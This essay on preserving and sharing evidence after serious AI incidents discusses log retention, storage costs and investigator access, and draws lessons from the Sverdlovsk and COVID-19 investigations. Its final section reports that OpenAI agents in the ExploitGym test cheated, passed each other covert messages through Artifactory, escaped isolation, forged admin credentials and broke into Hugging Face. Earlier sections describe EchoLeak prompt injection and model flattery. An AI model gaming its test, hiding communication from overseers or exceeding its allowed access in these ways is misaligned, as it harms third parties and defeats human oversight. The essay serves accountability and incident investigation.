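# Preserving evidence after serious AI incidents: what must be kept, who holds it, and how other countries could examine it

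## What evidence an AI incident leaves and how it is lost

A serious AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes grave harm, or escapes its developer's control. Investigators, whether regulators, courts or foreign governments, have to work out what the system did and why. Nearly all the evidence is computer files, and most of them are held by the company that built or ran the system, which may be at fault. That company routinely deletes such files because storage costs money, customers ask for privacy, and new versions of a model replace old ones. Evidence can therefore be lost without anyone meaning to hide it, and an outsider will usually struggle to tell innocent loss from concealment.

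A car crash in Florida shows the same problem in a simpler machine. On 25 April 2019 a Tesla running on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance software, killed Naibel Benavides Leon and gravely injured Dillon Angulo. *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*, by Thadani and Siddiqui, reports that the car uploaded a snapshot of what its cameras had detected to Tesla's servers. After receiving an automatic confirmation, it marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas normally do. An engineer on the Autopilot team testified that someone at Tesla had probably deleted the server copy too. Tesla told the plaintiffs that it did not have the data. In 2024 a hacker working for the plaintiffs found the car's copy within minutes, and Tesla later said in court that the data had been on its servers all along. That statement is hard to reconcile with the engineer's testimony, and an outsider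 has little means of checking either. The judge did not find enough evidence that Tesla's failure to produce the data was intentional, but she made the company pay what the plaintiffs had spent on retrieving it.

### Four kinds of evidence

An AI developer's records are more varied than a car's. Model weights are the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves, and anyone with a copy can run the model. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights from one point in training. Logs record the requests a system receives and the responses it gives. A transcript records one run of an AI agent (a system that acts through software tools), including its instructions, written reasoning, actions and results. Training records are the data, code, settings, reward signals and checkpoints that show how a developer made the model. Compute records show which chips ran which jobs, for whom and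 for how long.

| Evidence | Question it helps to answer | Usual holder | How it disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and checkpoints | What does this model do when someone puts it in the same situation again? | Developer | An update replaces the model; the developer deletes old checkpoints to free space |
| Logs and transcripts | What happened, and in what order? | Developer and deployer (the business that offers the system to users); a victim has the logs of its own machines | Log rotation deletes entries after a set number of days; temporary machines reset |
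| Training records | Why did the model tend to behave this way? | Developer | Staff overwrite datasets and settings, or never write down a change |
| Compute records | Did a training run or a copy of the model exist that nobody disclosed? | Cloud provider, or the developer where it owns the chips | Scheduling and monitoring software discards old job histories |

Investigators need more than a model's weights, which can mislead on their own. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of the company xAI, began to bring up alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI attributed this to a change in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation. An investigator with only the weights might well have found that the model did not behave this way. A few weeks earlier OpenAI had released an update that made its GPT-4o model overly flattering.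 The company's best explanation was that several changes to training, each apparently beneficial alone, had caused the problem in combination. Investigators would need a record of those changes to test that explanation.

Both examples come from Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, who start from the possible causes of an incident and ask what information would confirm or exclude each one. The causes may lie in the system's design and training, in what the agent encountered in use, or in a failure to observe, understand, decide or act correctly. Their list of information has three parts:

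- Activity logs: system prompts, user prompts, outside material such as web pages, the inputs and outputs of the software around the model (its scaffolding), the model's written reasoning, its responses and actions, and metadata such as timestamps and session identifiers.
- System documentation and access: technical documents, change logs, artefacts such as the scaffolding code, settings such as the exact version and random seed, and access to the model itself for anyone who needs to re-run the event.
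- Tool information: which tools the agent had and in which version, what they allowed it to do, how it obtained its credentials, what state each tool was in before and after, and any errors.

Ezell and colleagues propose that an incident report name the model version and include redacted logs, while the developer keeps the complete logs and produces them on request. The weakness of this arrangement is that the developer may delete the logs before anyone requests them. In 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a breach of its rules. Anthropic and OpenAI also both offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. Ezell and colleagues accept a limited default period, but they would have the developer extend it if an investigation began and keep logs longer for riskier uses such as financial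 decisions.

That arrangement works only if somebody notices the incident in time. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites research on generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A harm that a customer first reports six weeks later falls outside a 30-day window.

Evidence can also be lost less visibly, when software wipes and restarts the temporary machines that agents often work in. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most of the transcripts that outside investigators later read were missing a small piece, partly because of such resets, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

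### What decays first

Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, rank the evidence by how fast it decays. Ordinary computer forensics has long used such an order, which tells investigators to collect memory before disks and disks before archives. Their version for AI systems runs from the most fleeting to the most durable:

1. The memory of the AI chips, which may change within a single request.
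2. The assembled context window, meaning everything the model received as input at that moment.
3. Network traffic and calls to tools while in transit.
4. The ordinary memory of the host machine and the state of the agent software.
5. Logs of requests and responses.
6. The retrieval store, a collection of documents from which the system looks things up.
7. Saved traces of the agent's actions, and its stored memory.
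8. Checkpoints and weights.
9. Training data and the history of how the developer produced the model.

A duty to preserve comes too late for the first three, because nothing exists to preserve unless someone had already switched on recording. The fourth can be recovered in principle, though investigators lack good tools for it. Logs are easy to collect when they exist, but often they do not. Any workable rule therefore has to begin with a duty to record that applies before the incident.

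The durable items at the bottom of the list are often the most useful for explaining the cause, but they usually remain with the developer, and the party that suffers the harm first can seldom access them. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call this property of the order an inversion.

The ranking measures only natural decay, and weights score well on that. But a holder can also delete evidence on purpose or to save space, and an old checkpoint is among the more vulnerable items because it is large and has little commercial use.

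Neither this order nor the list by Ezell and colleagues includes compute records. The omission matters little for a single misbehaving AI office assistant, but is serious when the question is whether a model copied itself to other machines or whether its developer kept training it past the stated end date. In those cases, a cloud provider's job records may be the only evidence that the developer does not control.

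### What an investigator can conclude at each level of access

An investigator's access to this evidence limits what the investigation can establish. Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish three levels of access. White-box access covers the weights, checkpoints, training data and the process that produced them. The developer typically has it. Grey-box access covers the deployment but not the model's internals: logs, prompts, the retrieval store, the agent's traces and its configuration. A business that runs someone else's model usually has this level of access. Black-box access covers only inputs, outputs and other behaviour visible from outside, and an external regulator often starts there. In practice, an investigator may have only part of a level, such as the weights without the training data, or the logs without the system prompts.

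They use one invented incident to illustrate all three levels. A financial advice firm uses an assistant built on another company's model, with a retrieval store and a tool that can execute transactions after policy checks. Over several weeks the assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product, and finally makes an unauthorised transaction. The cause might be poisoned training examples, a corrupted document in the retrieval store, a malicious instruction hidden in the assistant's input, a model update, or a weakness in the checks on the transaction tool.

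| Investigator | What it examines | What it can conclude | What stays open | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider (white-box) | Weights, fine-tuning data, training settings | Poisoned examples in the fine-tuning data account for the steering | Strict proof, since methods for tracing behaviour to data are approximate | High |
| Advice firm (grey-box) | Prompts, retrieval store, tool traces, policy-check logs | The suspect document alone does not reproduce the behaviour; the policy checks ran as configured | Whether the fault lies inside the model | Medium |
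| Regulator (black-box) | Reported outputs and version names | The assistant steered clients systematically | Whether the model or its inputs caused it | Low |

The regulator also cannot test the version that caused the harm, because the provider has updated the model by the time the investigation begins. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose "model version attestation", a verifiable, time-stamped link between an observed behaviour and the exact model, settings and retrieved documents that produced it. They list it as a missing capability, so a version name in a log may not be enough.

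Their confidence grades measure how much evidence an investigator can see, but not whether the investigator has an interest in the answer. In the example, the high-confidence finding comes from the provider and happens to count against it. If the provider had looked at the same data and reported nothing unusual, the firm's evidence would have cleared one document and the policy checks, and the regulator could not have contradicted anyone. This seems to me the main argument for giving outsiders more than black-box access, and it holds even if providers are usually honest.

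EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant leak confidential data without any action by the user. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it. Ezell and colleagues could tell from the public notices that the software around the model had caught neither the malicious input nor the harmful output. They could not tell whether the model failed to distinguish the hidden command from a user's request, or distinguished it and complied anyway. An investigator would want the email as the system received it, the intermediate prompts and the model's written reasoning to decide between the two. Even the reasoning would not settle the matter, because it does not always match the process that led to the action.

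### Preserving, handing over and giving access

The phrase "keeping the evidence" often covers three different duties. A duty to preserve forbids the holder from deleting, altering or overwriting specified files for a set period, and the files stay where they are. A duty to hand over custody requires the holder to transfer the files, or a verified copy, to another custodian, meaning a person or body that holds them and is responsible for their integrity. That custodian must maintain a chain of custody, which is a record of who held each item, when, and what they did to it. A duty to give access requires the holder to let an investigator examine the files, wherever they are.

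Any of these can exist without the others. In the Tesla case, the plaintiffs could recover the recording because the Florida Highway Patrol kept the car's control units for five years. The police had custody but no useful access, because they could not read the chip themselves and the Tesla technician they asked for help told them the data was corrupted. After the July 2026 incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main model involved, and METR could not query it, although it could read transcripts on OpenAI's premises.

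Trying to access evidence can also damage it. Tesla proposed powering on the control unit to see what it held. An expert for the plaintiffs warned that this would start automatic processes, possibly including a software update, on the device that stored the evidence. The hacker worked from a forensic copy instead.

Transferring custody of model weights creates a second copy that a thief could run, so a developer has a legitimate reason to resist it. Giving investigators access at the developer's own site, or through an interface built for investigators, avoids creating that copy. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers set up programmes for such access. With either kind of access, however, the developer remains the custodian of evidence about itself.

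### What an advance agreement adds

Authorities can ask a company to preserve its records after an incident, but some may already have been deleted. Stan (2026), in *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*, reported on 4 August that fifteen state attorneys general had told OpenAI to preserve all its records of the breach. The attack had ended three weeks earlier. On a 30-day deletion schedule, records from before 5 July would already have been deleted by then. Nothing suggests that OpenAI deleted its internal test records on such a schedule, but the attorneys general had no say in whether it did.

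An advance agreement can make the duty to preserve evidence begin as soon as an incident occurs, without waiting for a letter requesting it. It can also require a company to create records it would not otherwise make. The agreement can set the scope of the duty before anyone knows whose interests the records will harm, when a company is probably most willing to accept a broad one. Foreign authorities stand to gain the most from such an agreement because their letters may not legally bind anyone.

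Xiyue (2026) notes in *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident*, a self-described early-stage forum proposal, that in the first six hours the laboratory has the fastest access to the evidence and also has financial and reputational reasons to settle on an explanation quickly. Xiyue proposes that the laboratory secure the logs, record the versions and restrict access before it interprets anything, under standards set in advance. The proposal does not test whether a laboratory under pressure would comply, but the sequence is sensible because an investigator can revise a hasty explanation later, provided the files still exist.

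As for what an agreement should list, Sidhu and colleagues offer the nearest thing to a draft. Their guidelines on traceability call for:

- inputs, outputs, model version, settings and other data from the running system;
- a complete, time-stamped history of changes, including model updates, fine-tuning, changes to safety layers and tools, and approvals to deploy;
- outside sources that helped to identify or confirm an incident, such as user reports and news coverage;
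- changes in safeguards, operating procedures and oversight;
- storage that makes unauthorised changes detectable, limits who can read the records, and logs every reading.

The fourth item goes beyond most technical lists. It would help an investigator find out whether somebody had weakened a safeguard the week before the incident, and who had agreed to it. The fifth addresses the problem that whoever holds the evidence may have an interest in the outcome. One way to satisfy it is to give an outsider a short digital fingerprint of each file early on. Some laws set retention periods, but the guidelines don't, so a company could satisfy every item and still delete everything after a month.

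Under the same guidelines, companies should protect privacy by collecting only the personal data that incident detection and documentation strictly require, pseudonymising logs where feasible, and assessing the risk that someone could re-identify the people in them. Sidhu and colleagues acknowledge that this conflicts with full traceability and let each organisation decide how to balance the two. An agreement between companies and governments could hardly do the same, because each organisation would then decide how much evidence against itself to keep.

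### What preservation would cost

Companies may object that keeping all this costs too much. A rough estimate is enough to test that. For a model with one trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights), a copy that can only run the model needs 2 bytes per parameter, or 2 terabytes (TB) in total.

A full training checkpoint is several times larger than the weights alone because it includes the optimizer state, the running statistics that the training algorithm keeps for each parameter. Mazzie (2026), in *Deep Dive Into Checkpointing*, notes that the optimizer state often makes up most of the checkpoint. *Tips and tricks for performing large model checkpointing*, a guide from the cloud company Nebius, counts 12 bytes per parameter, while the storage specialist Lockwood uses 16. At 16 bytes per parameter, the checkpoint for a one-trillion-parameter model takes up 16 TB.

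The July 2026 incident gives a rough idea of how much storage transcripts need. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and the transcripts that METR reviewed often ran to many millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. If there were 30,000 transcripts of 5 million tokens each, at 4 bytes per token, they would take up 600 gigabytes, less than a third of the size of the weights. The table adds larger categories and assumes that storage costs $25 per terabyte per month.

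| What the company keeps | Assumption | Size | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights that can run | 1 trillion parameters × 2 bytes | 2 TB | $50 |
| One full training checkpoint | 1 trillion parameters × 16 bytes | 16 TB | $400 |
| Transcripts of the incident | 30,000 × 5 million tokens × 4 bytes | 0.6 TB | $15 |
| Training text in tokenised form | 20 trillion tokens at 3 TB per trillion | 60 TB | $1,500 |
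| Disk images of the agents' machines | 30,000 × 10 gigabytes | 300 TB | $7,500 |
| Every hourly checkpoint of a 90-day run | 2,160 × 16 TB | 34,560 TB | $864,000 |
| All agent traffic for a year | 100 million runs a day × 1 million tokens × 4 bytes | 146,000 TB | $3.65 million |

The first three rows total 18.6 TB, which would cost less than $6,000 a year to store. If the transcript figure is too low by a factor of ten, the total rises to 24 TB, which would still be inexpensive to store. A second copy with an independent custodian would double the storage bill, and securing that copy would cost far more than the disks. Analysing the evidence also costs more than keeping it. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 in AI model credits to analyse the July material over six days, roughly seventy times the annual storage cost estimated here.

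The objection therefore fails for the core evidence of one incident, though it has force against a rule to keep everything. Storing hourly checkpoints of a single training run would cost about $10 million a year, whereas storing weekly ones takes 208 TB and costs about $5,200 a month. Keeping a year of all agent traffic would cost even more, and almost all of it would be the private business of people uninvolved in any incident.

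Some kinds of training data are easier to keep than others. Lockwood's *storage for LLM training* puts the text for leading models at dozens of terabytes, which any large developer can afford to keep. Raw web pages, images, video and the transcripts that models generate during reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) can take far more space. Copyright claims or requests to erase personal data may also require a developer to delete some of its data.

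Liability may deter companies from keeping records more than any of these costs. Ezell and colleagues observe that organisations do not know what legal exposure they create by documenting an incident and sharing the record, and that this uncertainty discourages thorough reporting. A company that can easily afford another 19 TB of disk may therefore still prefer a short retention period.

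## Two biological events investigated without agreed evidence rules: Sverdlovsk and COVID-19

A government can have as much reason as a company to keep little evidence about itself, and foreign investigators usually cannot get a court to order it to keep more. No agreement made before the two disputed outbreaks in this section specified what the authorities had to keep or who could examine it. In 1979, an anthrax epidemic killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Scientists located its source fifteen years later, although the security service had taken the hospital records. The origin of COVID-19, which appeared in Wuhan in December 2019, remains unresolved, and investigators are still asking for records.

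### Sverdlovsk: evidence outside the KGB's control

Soviet officials blamed the 1979 anthrax outbreak on contaminated meat, while American agencies blamed spores from Compound 19, a military microbiology facility in the city. In 1988 Soviet physicians visited the United States and described 96 cases, most of them gastrointestinal. Four of the scientists who later refuted the meat explanation heard the physicians present it and found it plausible but in need of more evidence (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, 1994).

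Their team reached the city only in June 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. Local medical officials told them that the KGB had confiscated the hospital and public health records. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* cites reports that the KGB destroyed most of the hospital records. Some information evidently survived, because KGB records supplied the list of 68 dead that the Russian government used in 1992 to compensate families. The team combined that list with evidence from people and institutions that the KGB had missed or could not reach:

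- Pathologists had notes on 42 autopsies, and tissue specimens also survived.
- Relatives and friends of 43 of the dead described where the victims had lived, worked and travelled. The team also interviewed nine survivors or their relatives.
- Gravestones in the cemetery section for anthrax victims gave names and birth dates.
- Veterinary reports recorded anthrax in livestock south of the city.
- An American research centre in Boulder, Colorado, had archived wind readings from the city's airport.

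Meselson and colleagues mapped the probable daytime locations of 66 patients in the week of 2 April 1979. Fifty-seven fell within a strip about 4 km long, running from Compound 19 to the southern city limit, and three more patients lived in it. Five patients who lived and worked elsewhere had attended military reserve classes inside the strip, and those classes began on Monday 2 April. Between that morning and the first recorded illness, the wind blew along the strip only on 2 April. Livestock had died in six villages along the same line, up to 50 km away. The team concluded that the spores escaped from Compound 19 on 2 April.

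They could not establish what work was done at the compound or why the spores escaped. They could work out the place and date from outside traces, but only the facility's operators had the records that would show the cause. An AI investigator who sees only a system's outward behaviour is in much the same position. An official admission did not explain the cause either. In May 1992 a newspaper quoted President Yeltsin as saying that the KGB had admitted military responsibility, but he released no details, and the chairman of his own disarmament committee then expressed doubt.

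The tissue proved useful long afterwards. A re-examination led the team to remove three people from its list of anthrax deaths. In *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens*, Sahl, Pearson and colleagues (2016) sequenced the bacterium's genome, which no laboratory could have done in 1979. An original specimen lets later investigators ask questions that nobody thought of, or could answer, at the time. A preserved checkpoint of an AI model would do the same, since researchers could examine it with new methods.

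### COVID-19: what investigators requested and what China says it provided

In May 2020 the governing assembly of the World Health Organization (WHO) asked its Director-General to help identify the source of the virus. WHO and China agreed terms in July, and a joint team of Chinese and foreign scientists worked in Wuhan in January and February 2021. The foreign members spent 28 days there, but only 14 of those days were for joint work, the epidemiologist Thea Fischer said at WHO's *Press briefing by the international team studying the origins of the COVID-19* (2021). The team's leader, Peter Ben Embarek, said the team had received a lot of data, some raw and some already processed. The United States, Japan, Britain and other governments complained that the study had started late and lacked complete, original data and samples (Fortune, 2021).

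An advisory group of scientists returned to the question in WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025). The group had no original raw data from any source. Several requests were still open when it finished:

| Material requested | What it would help to establish | Position in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 508 virus sequences from patients in January and February 2020, uploaded to a Chinese database | How the virus varied early in the outbreak | WHO asked the database for access; the sequences remain unreleased |
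| Species, numbers, source farms and test details for animals sold at Wuhan's markets | Whether infected animals reached the city, and from where | China has not supplied precise information |
| Staff health records, biosafety documents and audits from Wuhan laboratories | Whether a laboratory accident could have started the outbreak | China refused; laboratory representatives had given verbal assurances |
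| Material behind government reports on a possible laboratory leak | Whether the evidence supports those reports | Governments had not granted access; Germany replied that its report was still in preparation |

The group judged that the available data best supported an animal origin. It could not confirm or rule out a laboratory accident because it lacked the records needed to assess one.

China disputes the charge of withholding. The National Health Commission's *WHO-convened Global Study of the Origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2021) records a press conference at which Liang Wannian, who led the Chinese experts, said that both sides had analysed the same data together in Wuhan. He said that Chinese law prevented visitors from photographing or removing some of the data, and that sharing some patient data required the patients' consent. He also thought it unrealistic for visitors to read every original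 record, and said that some early samples no longer existed because nobody had understood the disease at first. China Daily's *China releases chronicle of international cooperation on WHO-convened Global Study of Origins* (2021) reports that China also arranged a video conference in 2020 between WHO experts and the Wuhan Institute of Virology's coronavirus team. As for further laboratory inquiries, the Chinese government has proposed similar investigations in other countries where scientists did comparable research.

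Liang's account and the complaints about missing data are partly compatible. Foreign scientists could have seen a database in Wuhan and gone home without a copy, so nobody else could check their reading of it. The same problem would arise if investigators read an AI company's transcripts at its offices and the company later deleted them. Whoever grants this kind of access should therefore also have to preserve the records after the investigators leave.

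Some evidence disappeared, though not necessarily through concealment. Many early cases had links to the Huanan Seafood Market, which the authorities closed on 1 January 2020 and disinfected. WHO's advisory group thinks it likely that many animals were gone before anyone could sample them. Chinese scientists took swabs from the market, but some of the genetic data from January 2020 became available only in 2023. Disinfection was a reasonable response to an outbreak, and an AI developer will likewise want to reset machines and patch software quickly. But the developer can copy a disk before wiping it, and the market's cleaners had no equivalent option.

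### The removed sequences

The clearest example of an outside copy involves a small set of virus data that scientists at Wuhan University deposited in March 2020 in the Sequence Read Archive, a public database of the US National Institutes of Health. The data came from trials of a diagnostic test, which included swabs from 45 outpatients. In June the scientists asked the archive to remove the data, and staff did so the next day.

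In *Recovery of Deleted Deep Sequencing Data* (2021), Bloom describes noticing the gap when a table in another group's paper listed 241 sequencing runs from the project that the archive no longer showed. The archive had also stored files on Google's cloud, and Bloom guessed that the removal might not have reached them. He worked out the addresses and recovered 97 of the 99 runs he wanted. Other people had downloaded the remaining two before the removal. From this material he reconstructed partial sequences of 13 early viruses.

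Bloom saw no scientific reason for the removal and thought it had obscured relevant evidence. The scientists had told the archive that they were moving the data to another website, but Bloom found no sign that they had. In July 2021 a Chinese vice minister of health said instead that the scientists thought they should withdraw the data because the journal publishing their study had dropped the paragraph saying where the data were. The vice minister also said that the scientists had collected no sample before 30 January 2020, which made the data less useful for tracing the virus's origin.

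*A critical reexamination of recovered SARS-CoV-2 sequencing data* (Débarre and Hensel, 2024) largely supports the scientists. The publisher confirmed to Débarre and Hensel that it had cut the paragraph. The scientists received their proofs between 9 and 12 June and requested the removal on 16 June. Their published paper still listed the mutations, and the table that had alerted Bloom gave 30 January as a collection date. Débarre and Hensel conclude that allegations of a cover-up were unwarranted. The innocent explanation looks considerably stronger, although it still does not match the reason given in the original request.

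The table matters more for designing an evidence rule than the motive for the removal does. Another group had compiled it in March 2020, before any dispute, and it both revealed the removal and corroborated the scientists' dates. An AI company that has done nothing wrong could benefit in the same way from depositing records with an outsider, but the outsider must be able to refuse a request to delete them. The archive was supposed to be permanent, yet it removed data at a depositor's request, and the cloud copy survived only by luck. The archive held more than 13 million runs, so its staff could not check the reasons for every removal.

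### What the law required

Neither the Soviet Union nor China had an international duty to preserve this evidence for investigators. In 1979 the International Health Regulations, WHO's binding rules on disease reporting, covered only a few diseases, and anthrax was not one of them. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned developing and stockpiling biological weapons but created no body to carry out inspections. A government that suspected a breach could consult the other government or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The UN Secretary-General's mechanism for investigating alleged use of these weapons came later.

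By 2019, revised regulations covered any event that might become an international health emergency. A government had to notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing such an event and then keep sending the detailed information "available to it", including laboratory results where possible. This wording left a gap because it did not cover samples that had been destroyed. WHO could offer to help assess the event on site, but the government could decline. The regulations set no period for keeping samples or laboratory files, but they barred governments from keeping personal data longer than necessary.

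Later reforms did not close this gap. The 2024 amendments to the regulations introduced a higher alert level, the pandemic emergency, and new arrangements for financing and implementation. WHO's member states adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, and it needs sixty ratifications to take effect. It provides for sharing pathogen samples and sequences under an annex. Neither text creates a general duty to preserve evidence for an investigation into an outbreak's origins or gives foreign investigators a right to examine it. Prompt sharing would help by leaving copies of some sequences abroad, but it would not preserve a laboratory's staff health records or safety audits.

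### Preserve before assigning blame

In Wuhan, an early theory about the outbreak's cause affected which patients doctors counted. Under the first case definition, patients with a link to the Huanan market could qualify with one fewer clinical criterion than other patients. The definition also missed mild cases. When researchers later searched 76,253 medical files for earlier infections, they again used strict criteria, which limits what the negative result can prove.

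An AI developer could make the same mistake within hours. If its staff decide that a badly configured test environment caused an incident, they may save the network settings but not the training records. A preservation duty should therefore list the required evidence in advance and begin when a defined event occurs, regardless of the suspected cause.

Liang's point about the lost samples shows the limit of this approach. People cannot preserve evidence of an event they have not yet recognised, so ordinary logs also need a minimum retention period.

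### Keep copies outside the suspect's control

Tests use up blood and tissue, so only a limited number of laboratories can repeat them. When studies suggested that the virus had circulated in Italy before the Wuhan outbreak, WHO arranged for a laboratory in Rotterdam to retest remaining samples, and it could not confirm the result. Digital evidence avoids this limit because many laboratories can each hold an identical copy of a log file. If the developer lodges the file's digital fingerprint (a hash commitment) at the start, any of them can later check that nobody has changed the file.

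Model weights are harder to place with an outsider, because anyone who stole the extra copy could run the model. Dangerous pathogens pose a similar problem, and governments restrict who may hold them. A sensible arrangement would give an outside custodian the fingerprints and suitably redacted logs immediately, but keep the weights in sealed storage until the parties agree on a secure way to examine them.

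Forgery is probably the more serious weakness. Faking the Sverdlovsk evidence would have required making gravestones, family memories, veterinary reports and weather readings held in Colorado agree with one another. A developer, or an AI agent with permission to write to its own logs, could generate a million plausible log entries overnight. A fingerprint would not reveal the forgery if the file was already false when the developer lodged it.

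The best protection is to compare records from custodians who do not depend on one another. For an attack on another company, these could include the victim's logs and a cloud provider's job records. An incident confined to the developer's own machines may leave no such records. In that case, fingerprints of the files would have to be sent outside the company automatically while the system runs, before anyone has a reason to change the files. Even that does not help if the software producing the logs is compromised.

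### Agree on access before there is an accused

Meselson's early requests to send independent scientists to Sverdlovsk failed. He renewed them in 1986, but the visit did not take place until 1992. For COVID-19, WHO and China negotiated the terms of their study more than six months after the outbreak began. By then, asking for a Wuhan laboratory's health records implied an accusation. Under an agreement made beforehand, every laboratory doing certain work could have accepted the same request for records. China's proposal to investigate laboratories elsewhere may have been meant to deflect attention, but in such an agreement it would have been an ordinary reciprocal term.

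An AI agreement could require all developers above a given level of capability to keep the same records, whatever their nationality. It should also cover the evidence held by a government that makes an accusation. WHO could not examine the material behind several governments' assessments of the laboratory hypothesis, and a government that blames a foreign AI company might also rely on secret intelligence. The accusation would be easier to test if an examiner accepted by both sides could see that material.

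Evidence rules agreed in advance would probably have achieved little in Sverdlovsk. If Compound 19 was doing work that the weapons treaty prohibited, the Soviet government was already breaking that treaty and had little reason to respect a rule on evidence. Such rules might have achieved more in Wuhan, where refusing to produce a listed record would have been a breach rather than a negotiating position, but they still could not have forced China to comply. AI companies are easier to compel because they answer to courts in the countries where they operate. That advantage disappears if a company's home government also holds the evidence or decides to protect the company from a foreign investigation.

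## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents through ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit security flaws. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access. Some of the tasks were probably impossible, and agents given one began looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents found that they could leave messages for one another in Artifactory, a service that supplied them with software packages. They reached the internet, found Hugging Face users' login credentials that were already public, and between 11 and 13 July took control of parts of Hugging Face's production systems. About 700 agents joined the attack. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous behaviour, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring software worked.

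Nobody had agreed beforehand what evidence OpenAI should keep after such an incident or whom it should let investigate. OpenAI still kept a great deal, and nine days after linking its agents to the attack it agreed to let outsiders investigate. The incident is therefore a fairly good test of how far voluntary cooperation can go.

### How the two companies matched their records

Hugging Face noticed the attack first. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, its log of the attacker's actions contained more than 17,000 events. Its staff used them to reconstruct a timeline, list the credentials the attacker had touched and separate real damage from decoys. The log did not show who the attacker was. Hugging Face could tell that an autonomous system of AI agents was responsible, but not which model the agents used. It reported the attack to law enforcement.

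OpenAI had the opposite problem, because it held the agents' transcripts but did not know that the agents had attacked anyone. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August describes how the company found out. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later a security alert led OpenAI staff to the ExploitGym runs. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on a third company's platform. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials. Its investigators had also found the same account and the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server.

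This match is strong evidence because each company recorded the details before it knew what the other held. The end date has similar support. Hugging Face reports cutting off the attackers on 13 July, and METR found transcripts in which agents lost access at that time.

Hugging Face's records contained less evidence of motive than the transcripts, which only OpenAI had. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's later technical account, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously (Fortune, 2026). But METR found from the transcripts that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, and joined it anyway because they thought it would help the group cheat.

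### When the duty to preserve would have begun

OpenAI had reasons to start preserving evidence well before 20 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or did not act on. Agents had been leaving notes for one another in Artifactory since May, during training. On 27 June an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded Artifactory. OpenAI says its incident response leaders did not yet understand what the message board meant.

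What a preservation duty would have saved depends on which of these events triggers it:

| Date | Event | Evidence that a duty starting then would have covered |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to the agents' message board | The early board and the runs using it, while both were active |
| 5 July | Staff discover an administrator-level break-in to Artifactory | The early board, just before OpenAI rebuilt the service |
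| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off the attackers | The later board, a week before OpenAI copied it |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack | The later board and the transcripts that METR studied |

On 13 July only Hugging Face knew about the attack, so a duty on OpenAI would have had no practical effect that day. The discovery of an unauthorised administrator account on 5 July would have been a better trigger, because staff can recognise such an account without knowing whether the agents behind it have harmed anyone outside the company.

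The two reports differ on what happened to the early board. OpenAI states that it took the compromised service offline on 5 July and preserved its storage. METR writes that OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the service on 6 July and attested that this had erased all the messages on the board. Both statements could be true if the old messages survive in the preserved storage, but then the outside investigators did not see them. METR received one transcript from before the switch and saw no board activity from 26 June to 6 July. OpenAI attested that no critical steps were missing from that period, but METR could not check this.

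After 20 July, OpenAI had to repair its systems and save evidence at the same time. Staff disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages, reinstalled compromised machines and began rebuilding the affected cluster. They also removed the agents' public files from the third company's platform, using a process meant to preserve the files. OpenAI does not say in its report whether anyone copied the disks of the compromised machines before reinstalling them.

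### What survived

METR worked mainly from two sources, a copy of the later message board and a set of transcripts. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. The copy held about 20 million files and folders, of which 1.2 million began with the letters that agents used to mark their messages. METR decoded these into more than 70,000 messages and files. With help from an OpenAI researcher, METR also examined the remaining entries and found nothing that looked like deliberate communication.

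The agents could probably have tampered with this board before OpenAI copied it. They had forged administrator credentials for Artifactory on 13 July and gained wider control on 19 July. In the transcripts, METR found agents that tried to edit or delete messages, but none that succeeded. It considers a material alteration unlikely, partly because the agents had little reason to make one. But METR had no transcripts from 19 July, so it could not rule out changes made that day.

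There were about 1,300 transcripts, all of which included the agents' written reasoning. METR could measure how complete they were because the board was a second record of the same activity. It picked 100 messages at random from the board, searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one, and found it for 93. For six others it could identify the likely agent but not the action, often because the transcript broke off too early or a reset had wiped part of it. It could not trace the remaining message. METR concluded that the agents in its set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant board activity, and that the transcripts captured slightly over 90% of it.

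An investigator can use this method without trusting whoever selected the files, provided that the second record is sound. The method cannot detect agents that never wrote to the board. Agents also passed some information through other channels, including outside services, though METR's scans suggested that these carried only a small share of the communication.

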